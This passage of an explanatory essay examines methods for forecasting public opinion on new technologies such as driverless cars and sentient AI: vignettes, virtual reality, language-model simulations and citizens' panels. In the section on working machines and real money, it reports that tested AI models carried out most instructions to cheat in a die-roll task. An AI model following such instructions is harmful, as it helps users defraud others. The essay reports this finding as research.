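Sentient AI does badly on all of these criteria. Without an agreed test for sentience, nobody can say what readiness level it has reached. Legal rights for machines would affect companies, courts and owners over decades. An AI that outperformed people at nearly everything would be even more disruptive. Researchers could study smaller parts of these topics, for example by staging an encounter with a customer-service chatbot that says it is in distress. That would show how people treat a machine that appears to suffer, but not what laws they would support if they knew that millions of machines were really suffering.

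The advice is about forecasts, so some vignettes about sentient AI can still be useful for other purposes. But it means that experimental forecasts will be weakest for the machines policymakers know least about. Waiting for a prototype also leaves less time to change the technology before changes become expensive, which is part of Collingridge's dilemma.

Meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee a good forecast, either. Rahwan and colleagues use driverless cars as a model case and put them at level 7 or 8 by 2015, when American states were already allowing tests on public roads. But Bonnefon and colleagues asked people about cars they would own, and driverless cars arrived as taxis. Rahwan and colleagues say the dilemma studies influenced policy recommendations and legislation, but that influence doesn't show that the studies forecast anything correctly.

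### The same dilemma in text and virtual reality

Researchers can easily test whether realism changes people's answers by presenting the same dilemma in several formats. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers. Many used the trolley problem, where saving five people means diverting a trolley towards one person, or the footbridge version, where it means pushing a man off a bridge. The table gives six of the review's comparisons.

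| Dilemma | Participants | Sacrificed one in text | Sacrificed one in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | 40 | 76% | 95% |
| Trolley | 60 | 77% | 82% |
| Footbridge | 40 | 20% | 70% |
| Footbridge | 62 | 10% | 63% |
| Footbridge | 40 | 41% | 54% |
| Footbridge | 107 | 31% | 43% |

In every comparison, people were more willing to sacrifice one person in virtual reality, but the gap ranged from 5 to 53 points. With samples this small, chance alone could explain the smaller gaps. Several of the footbridge studies also compared what people did in virtual reality with what they judged right in a survey, so the question changed along with the format. Chlond and colleagues' refrigerator study showed that changing the question alone can change the answers a lot.

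Driving dilemmas gave steadier results. In *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019), participants sat in a car heading for two obstacles, one in each lane, and chose which to spare. They saw either a realistic street or words on a grey background. In the first study, 43 participants used a headset and 42 used an ordinary screen. The second study gave 93 people headsets and varied how long they had to decide.

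Across all formats, participants spared children about 90% of the time, women about 60% and elderly people about 10%. The clearest difference between formats appeared in the second study, where participants valued elderly people more highly in the realistic scenes. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that the word "elderly" draws attention to age because it leaves out everything else about a person. Alternatively, the computer-drawn elderly people may have looked younger than intended. Cutting the time limit from about four seconds to less than two weakened the preference for the young, perhaps because people made mistakes.

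This is fairly good evidence that studying such choices doesn't require a headset, at least among students, who made up most of both samples. It is weaker evidence that the formats are equivalent, because the estimates for age were too imprecise to rule out sizeable differences between them. Bigman and Gray's criticism of the Moral Machine also applies to both formats, because a driver who has to hit somebody can't choose a policy of treating everyone equally, however realistic the street looks.

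The format matters in less dramatic situations too. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) presented ordinary traffic scenes, varying the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules and whether there was a collision. They compared text with video among 457 professional ethicists, then tested more immersive scenes on laypeople. Changing the format strengthened some effects and weakened others. They suggest that each format may convey certain kinds of information better. For example, a sentence can state that a driver is rushing an injured passenger to hospital, while someone watching a video has to notice it.

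None of these comparisons shows which format gives the better forecast, because nobody knows what the participants would do in a real emergency. But the Swiss citizenship study had real votes for comparison, and the format most like the voters' leaflets was not the most accurate.

### Why a realistic crash may be the wrong thing to simulate

Making a simulation more realistic can also make it less relevant. One driving study in Pucci and Gagliardi's review gave 32 people about two seconds to react in poor visibility. More than a third of those who faced five pedestrians in one lane and nobody in the other failed to save the five, presumably because they couldn't steer well enough in an emergency and not because they preferred to kill five people.

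Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* that people's choices in virtual crashes could guide the programming of driverless cars. Keeling (2017) made a related objection in a commentary with the same title, arguing that how people behave in a crash doesn't establish how a car ought to behave. Engineers can think carefully in a way that drivers under pressure can't, so they have no obvious reason to copy a driver's snap decision.

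Some of the same researchers wrote in 2019 that such studies are not meant to provide a blueprint for self-driving cars, but they hoped the results could inform debate and supply initial numbers for models of decision-making. Keeling's argument counts against using those numbers even as a starting point, unless someone explains why a hurried choice is better than a considered one.

The objection also applies to forecasting. With a fully driverless car, an engineer sets the rules months before a crash, passengers decide whether to ride, and most other people learn about the crash from the news. None of them has four seconds to choose a victim. A realistic simulation of a citizen's position might therefore be a news article about a crash, which is close to an ordinary vignette. Researchers need to decide whose decision they want to predict before they design the simulation.

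### Working machines and real money

Researchers can sometimes replace the description of a machine with a working one. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues did this to study cheating.

Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls totaled 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid 60. Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. The program followed the instructions, so the experiment involved no deception.

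| Who reported, and how | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program, using the participant's rule for each roll | About 75% |
| A program, trained on examples that the participant chose | About 50% |
| A program, following a dial set between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues think the examples and the dial made cheating easier because people could get a dishonest report without spelling out the lie.

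The experiment avoids several problems with vignettes. Participants didn't have to imagine the machine or predict their own behaviour, and lying earned them money, though never more than 25 cents. This makes the effect of the instructions more credible than a similar result from a questionnaire.

The percentages are less informative. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random had a 14% chance of choosing that setting, close to the 15% observed. Random choice among the three sets of examples would have given 33%. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed the reported numbers, but random settings would have raised those numbers too.

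A later study in the same paper shows how much a forecast depends on guessing the right technology. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, as people now do with chatbots, about 25% said they had asked for some cheating. If researchers had used only the dial to predict how people would instruct AI, they would have expected about 85%, even with real money and a working machine.

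More worryingly, AI models carried out about 60% to 95% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, while human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40%, depending on the task. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which newer models have since replaced. Adding a ban on the specific form of cheating to the end of the user's instructions greatly reduced the models' compliance. The accuracy of a forecast based on these rates would therefore depend on how companies design later models.

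The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 2*, a page about science fiction science, lists a "likely increase in tax fraud" as one of the method's insights. The evidence comes from a game in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed 35% of it to the Red Cross as a tax. On average, they intended human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machine agents to declare 82.9%. This gap could cost a treasury a lot if it held for real taxes. But 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, and nobody has compared the forecast with tax records.

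### Making a distant risk feel close

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool meant to make the future vivid by writing it into a person's own life. Participants answered questions about themselves, and AI programs used the answers to start a story. One program invented an event, another predicted how it would affect the participant, and a third turned this into a plot. The participant then wrote the story while a fourth program suggested the next few words.

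Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the system with 1,007 Americans on the risk of cuts to science funding and with 894 on the risk of a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants read a story by an expert instead, and others used the system to write about something unrelated. Compared with reading the expert's story, co-writing with the system made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. If these feelings follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves an average person to about the 64th percentile.

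The effects on policy opinions varied more. The system raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations more than the expert's story did, but support for science funding by only 0.16 more. Its effect on support for science funding compared with unrelated writing could have been due to chance. The science funding stories also differed in content as well as method. The expert's story was about a girl whose cancer was cured, while participants using the system wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist.

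A simulation can make a risk feel close even if the risk is unlikely or the story is inaccurate. A language model generated the consequences, and it could generate exaggerated ones just as easily. The software also accepts impossible scenarios, such as the one in the researchers' setup demonstration, in which gravity stops working.

The system may therefore be better at changing opinions than at forecasting them. For science funding, it had larger effects on people who knew little about the subject, and with sentient AI that would be nearly everyone. A survey taken after such a story would partly measure the effect of what the model happened to write. Researchers could test whether the stories improve forecasts by studying a service that is about to launch, such as driverless taxis in London. A random half of a sample would write about living with the taxis, the other half would read a plain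 description, and everyone would predict their own future opinion of the taxis. Two years after the launch, the researchers could ask for their opinions again and compare how accurately each half had predicted them.

### Asking a language model instead

The cheapest simulations use a language model instead of human participants. Researchers describe an imaginary person to the model, show it a vignette and ask how that person would answer. They repeat this for many imaginary people with both versions of the vignette. The predicted effect is the difference between the average answers to the two versions.

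Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (final version published by Ashokkumar and colleagues in *Nature*, 2026), used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. The economist Steve Bickley points out that the model predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, and that combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone.

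A model's predictions can correlate highly with real results and still have large errors. Suppose three changes to a vignette shift opinion by 2, 4 and 7 points, and the model predicts shifts of 4, 8 and 14. The correlation is perfect, but every prediction is double the true shift. Such a model can help researchers decide which of twenty features to test on people. Halving its predictions would correct them on a new subject only if the model exaggerates by the same factor there.

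More realistic simulations may not give better forecasts. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), a system based on a language model predicted the outcomes of 276 real-world experiments with 78% accuracy, but did poorly on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Most vignettes about future AI are about norms and ethical dilemmas. *The AI interviewer* describes another project in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where one feature changes the effect of another. In the invented example of robots that dispense medicine, the model might correctly predict that people want a nurse's approval, but miss that they care about it more in private homes than in hospitals.

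Language models do worse at estimating how many people hold a view. A Pew study, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), found that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, especially for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, found that simulated respondents also exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Simulations by the polling firm Verasight came within about 2 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions (Morris, Leff and Enns, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*). Verasight has an interest in this result because it sells surveys of real people, but Pew reached a similar conclusion.

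Giving a model more detail about the people it simulates barely improves its accuracy. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4.1 a long record of each of 1,784 people, including personality tests and financial decisions, and had it answer new questions as that person. InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026) reports that its accuracy was 0.748 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.746 when it had only 14 basic facts, such as age and income, and 0.629 for random answers. The simulated people were also more willing than the real ones to accept algorithms that make hiring decisions, so a company that used them to test reactions to its hiring software would probably have been too optimistic.

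Even a perfect imitation of today's respondents would not be enough to forecast opinion about a technology without precedent. It would give the same answers as a vignette experiment at lower cost, but those answers would still reflect the views of people with no experience of the technology. To forecast opinion after the technology arrives, a model would have to predict how experience will change people's minds, and its training data contain no such experience for sentient machines.

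Researchers could test whether a model can predict changes in public opinion by using a change that has already happened. They could take a model whose training data end before September 2023, give it GrowSF's first poll on driverless taxis, and ask it what San Francisco's voters would say in July 2025. A model that missed most of the 23-point rise in support would deserve little trust on less familiar subjects. A model that predicted the rise would be more promising, but its success might not carry over to sentient machines, which have no precedent as close as ordinary taxis are to driverless ones.

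## Should policy follow the majority's answers?

Suppose a vignette study has none of the problems described so far. Every respondent pictures the right machine, answers sincerely and will give the same answer in ten years. The study finds that 80% think a driverless car that can't avoid a crash should spare a child rather than an elderly person. A legislator who wants to turn this finding into a rule still needs an argument that the law should follow the majority's view on this question.

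### The missing premises

Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Most people judge that the car should spare the child.
2. A car should do whatever most people judge it should do.
3. So the car should spare the child.
4. The law should require cars to do what they should do.
5. So the law should require cars to spare the child.

The perfect study establishes step 1. People usually leave out steps 2 and 4, which are normative claims that no measurement of opinion can establish. Asking the public whether it accepts step 2 wouldn't help, because a majority in favour would convince only someone who already believed that majority opinion settles such questions.

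People can approve of a behavior morally and still oppose a law requiring it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's respondents, for example, approved morally of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but tended to oppose a law requiring such cars. A legislator who trusts majorities should therefore at least ask people about the law itself.

One defense of step 2 is that majorities are good judges of right and wrong. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when this holds for a question with two possible answers. If 1,001 people judge independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, perhaps because of a common prejudice, the majority will be wrong about 99.9% of the time. A bigger sample makes the majority more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second, and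 the survey can't show which case applies.

People can also defend following the majority without assuming that it is right. A democrat may say that the majority has the authority to decide anyway, as it does in an election. A cautious official may say only that ignoring public opinion has bad consequences.

### What public judgement offers a legislator

The democratic defence of following the majority starts from the fact that a self-driving car's design will reflect somebody's values. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) attributes to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich the argument that people disagree about which moral principles are true, so cars need a compromise that society broadly accepts. Engineers know more than the public about sensors, but that doesn't entitle them to decide who should face more risk.

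This is a good reason to consult the public, though a survey is a weak substitute for a vote. Voters usually hear from both sides and know that the result will bind them, while survey respondents may treat the question as a puzzle. Keeling agrees that a solution needs broad acceptance but denies that this is enough. If the public's preferences alone determined the rule, nobody could object to it on the ground that it was immoral.

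A more modest argument for following the majority is that ignoring it could provoke a backlash. Awad and colleagues warned governments to expect anger if self-driving cars that ignored age killed children. Such anger could delay safer cars whether or not the public was right about age. But a government that expects anger can also explain its rule in advance, so it doesn't have to adopt the majority's view.

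Vignettes can also reveal considerations that experts missed. Cecchini and colleagues found that the driver's character affected moral judgements of ordinary traffic scenes more consistently than whether the driver obeyed the rules or had a collision. They suggest that people may read something like character into a self-driving car's driving style, such as how hard it accelerates and brakes. A regulator who counted only violations and crashes would overlook this. Regulators can learn about such considerations from sound evidence that they affect people's judgements, without accepting that majorities should decide.

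### Prejudice, rights and the wrong question

A majority may be prejudiced. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, point out that designers are supposed to keep bias out of machines even when the surveyed population is biased, so designers already recognise a standard other than the majority's opinion. The same standard affects whom researchers survey, since excluding sadists from the sample, for example, requires a moral judgement before any answers are collected.

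This refutes the idea that majority support makes something right, but it doesn't show that people's judgements are worthless as evidence. Relying on experts instead raises the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide which experts to trust.

Individual rights are a more direct obstacle to following the majority, since they protect people even when most others would gain from violating those rights. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so treats them as mere instruments. That objection would still have applied if a poll had shown 90% support for the law.

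Other critics reject the question respondents are asked. According to Génova and colleagues, Hubert Etienne objected to using the Moral Machine to set norms and to settling ethical issues by a kind of vote. Abby Everett Jaques called the experiment "a monster" because it invites people to rank others by outward signs of social value, and so suggests that such signs matter morally. Her objection has less force against formats like Bigman and Gray's, which let respondents treat everyone equally. Still other critics say that the problem for driverless cars is how to avoid killing anyone, and respondents who must pick a victim don't have the option of better brakes or a lower speed limit.

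There may also be no majority view to follow. Suppose three equally large groups rank three policies for unavoidable crashes.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stay in lane | Fewest deaths | Children first |
| B | Fewest deaths | Children first | Stay in lane |
| C | Children first | Stay in lane | Fewest deaths |

Two-thirds prefer staying in lane to minimising deaths, two-thirds prefer minimising deaths to putting children first, and two-thirds prefer putting children first to staying in lane. Whichever policy the government adopts, a two-thirds majority would prefer one of the others, a problem Condorcet also described.

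Researchers who turn people's answers into instructions for a machine must also choose how to combine answers that differ. In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) examined a model, built on Moral Machine data, that assumed the weights people give to moral principles form a bell curve around their group's norm. Sivill doubted that this describes a real society. If half a country gave a child's life the same weight as an adult's and the other half gave it three times the weight, the average would be twice an adult's, and a car programmed with that average would follow a view that nobody held.

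### Keeling's defence of dilemma cases

Keeling argues that dilemma cases are relevant even if real cars will never face them. Physicists use a law about ideal gases, which don't exist, to explain how real gases behave. Similarly, a dilemma can isolate one feature of an action and show whether it matters morally.

In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car can brake, in which case the motorcycle will kill the people in the crowd, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake. If so, causing the least harm can't be all that matters, and the difference between killing people and letting them die may matter too. This conclusion would follow even if nobody expected such a crash.

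Critics also object that real crashes involve risks, whereas the outcomes in dilemmas are certain. Keeling replies with the standard model of decisions under risk:

expected value of an action = Σ (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

Suppose a car can stay in its lane, with a 2% chance of killing a child, or swerve, with a 2.5% chance of killing an adult cyclist. If each death is valued at −100, staying has an expected value of −2 and swerving −2.5, so the car should stay. If the child's death is instead valued at −150, staying has an expected value of −3, so the car should swerve. Sensors and crash data can supply the probabilities but not the values. Keeling argues that dilemmas help to settle which features the values should reflect.

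He concedes one criticism, that some philosophers' procedures for resolving dilemmas assume knowledge a car won't have and don't fit the way engineers build driving software. These procedures take a complete dilemma as input and return the permitted actions. He thinks dilemmas should instead inform discussions among engineers, philosophers and other affected people during design.

This is a defence of thought experiments rather than polls, but polls can test some of the claims made in thought experiments. For example, Keeling writes that most people think a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five others, and a vignette experiment can check whether they do. If the claim is true, a moral theory has to explain the judgement or explain it away, but the number of people who share the judgement doesn't determine whether it is right.

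### Combining lay and expert judgement

Cecchini and colleagues describe a middle position, a "hybrid" method that combines the public's intuitions with the views of ethicists, policymakers, and people with practical knowledge, such as engineers and drivers.

Following the majority's answers is easy when different groups agree. In one study, professional ethicists tended to judge ordinary traffic scenes alike even though they favoured different moral theories. That is encouraging for decisions about merging or giving way, but it is little guide to fatal crashes, and the public may not agree with the ethicists.

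When the groups disagree, somebody has to decide whose view prevails. One solution is to rule out options that violate constitutional rights and use public opinion to choose among the rest. A rule that sacrificed elderly people would then be prohibited however many people supported it, while the public could still influence how much a car slows down near a school. But whoever interprets the rights may settle most of the question before the public gets a say.

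Another solution is to require experts to respond when most people reject their recommendation, either by identifying a mistake in people's reasoning or by revising their own. This makes the disagreement useful, but it doesn't resolve it if neither side gives way. In a democracy, parliament then decides, within limits that the courts enforce.

### What Germany and the European Union did

*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a German commission, sets out 20 rules. The commission was chaired by a former constitutional judge, and its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, two car-company executives and a Catholic bishop. The ninth rule prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", such as age or gender, in unavoidable accidents. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number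 of injuries may be justifiable under the rule.

The last two parts of this rule seem to conflict. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving reconciled them by comparing such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Suppose, with invented figures, that everyone's yearly risk of dying in a crash with a driverless car is 10 in a million, and that programming cars to hit fewer people lowers it to 8 in a million. Each person gains before anyone knows who the victims will be. A rule that favours the young doesn't benefit everyone in this way, because people who are already old know it will raise their risk.

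However, the condition is hard to meet exactly. Someone who usually cycles alone, for example, knows they are likely to be in the smaller group. The commission itself could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and the car can save only some of them, and called for further study.

The commission did not rely on experiments for any of this. Its bibliography of 29 works includes the 2016 journal version of Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's surveys, but no passage or footnote refers to it. The rule on personal features rests on human dignity, and the commission cited the 2006 court judgment in support. The commission could not have overruled the Moral Machine's results because they came out later, in 2018.

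The commission wrote that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their own life for others. This conflicts with the surveys' moral ratings but fits the respondents' opposition to a legal requirement. Neither comparison shows that the commission considered the surveys.

The European Commission's expert group had better reason to use the experiments, because Bonnefon chaired it. Yet *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) cites the 2016 study and the Moral Machine only to describe what a dilemma is. The group took its principles from the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and it endorsed the ban on using age and gender in crash programming.

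Instead of prescribing an outcome for each dilemma, the group recommended distributing risk fairly during ordinary driving. Regulators would compare each category's share of the harm with its share of time on the road:

relative harm = share of deaths and injuries / share of time on the road

If cyclists accounted for 5% of road use and 15% of deaths and injuries, their ratio of harm to road use would be 3. Cars might then have to give cyclists more space, provided total harm to other road users didn't rise. If a crash still became unavoidable, the car's behaviour would be acceptable by default as long as it had followed these principles until then and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the situation.

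The group also suggested that cars could take more care around young children because their movements are hard to predict. This partly satisfies the public's wish to protect children, but for a different reason, which would also justify taking more care around a wheelchair user or a blind pedestrian.

| Question | Typical survey answer | German commission | European expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
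| Humans or animals? | Humans | Humans | No specific rule for crashes |
| More or fewer lives? | Save more | General programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable; no sacrificing one to save several | No fixed outcome |
| Young or old? | Young in forced choices | No distinction allowed | No distinction in crash programming; extra care around children in ordinary driving |
| Passengers or pedestrians? | Varies with the format | People who create the risk must not sacrifice bystanders, but have no duty to sacrifice themselves | Reduce unequal risk among road users |

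Rahwan and colleagues say that the dilemma studies influenced policy. These two reports contain more evidence that the studies influenced the agenda than that they influenced the recommendations. Bonnefon and colleagues noted in the European report that dilemmas had started a broad public debate, and asked policymakers to reassure people who feared that cars would choose victims by hidden criteria.

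The German government adopted an action plan in August 2017 to implement the commission's rules, as the law firm Bird & Bird reported in *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. An act of July 2021 then created the basic conditions for autonomous driving on public roads, according to a Bundestag paper. While parliament was considering the bill, one expert submitted a statement to the Bundestag on how well it dealt with cybersecurity, data protection and ethics. In 2022, the European Commission set approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*.

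### Panels that learn before they answer

Both expert reports left open how ordinary people should take part in such decisions. Bonnefon and colleagues made "inclusive deliberation" one of the European report's guiding principles and recommended citizen forums, in person and online, throughout the design of driverless cars. They consulted more narrowly themselves, holding one workshop with researchers, policymakers, associations and industry experts.

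A deliberative panel is one way to put the principle into practice. Organisers recruit a small group by lottery, often balancing it by age, sex and region. Members read briefings, question experts who disagree and argue in smaller groups before they vote or write recommendations. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members of the public and a chair, spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended changing the constitution. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban.

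Panels avoid some of the problems of vignettes. Members can ask what a car's sensors detect, so they don't have to guess. They can reject both options and propose a third. They also have time to form a view if they arrive without one, and they give reasons that a legislator can examine.

Citizens' panels also have weaknesses. A vote among 100 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and confident speakers may sway the others. Organisers choose the briefings and experts. Members also become less typical of the public as they learn, so their conclusions poorly predict how everyone else will react. Discussion can also harden worries, as it did in Britain's debate on genetically modified crops, so a government shouldn't hold a panel just to win people over.

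Organisers could combine vignette surveys with panel discussions by recruiting twice as many people as the panel needs, inviting a random half to join it, and giving both halves the same vignettes before and after the discussions.

| Method | What a legislator learns | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | How many people say they favour a rule | Many may not have thought about it |
| Vignette experiment | Which features of a case change people's judgement | Respondents can't question the options |
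| Expert commission | Which options are lawful and workable, and why | A few unelected people choose the values |
| Deliberative panel | What some ordinary people conclude after learning more, and why | The wider public hasn't gone through the same process |

Suppose a parliament is considering whether driverless cars should leave cyclists more room even if this slightly raises the risk to passengers. Engineers could estimate both risks, and lawyers could say whether the constitution allows the trade. A vignette experiment could measure how quickly support falls as the extra risk to passengers rises. A panel could then discuss how much extra risk is fair and whether a lower speed limit would make the trade unnecessary. If the panel accepted a risk that most survey respondents rejected, parliament would have to decide whether the panel's reasons were good enough to defend to voters who hadn't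 heard them.
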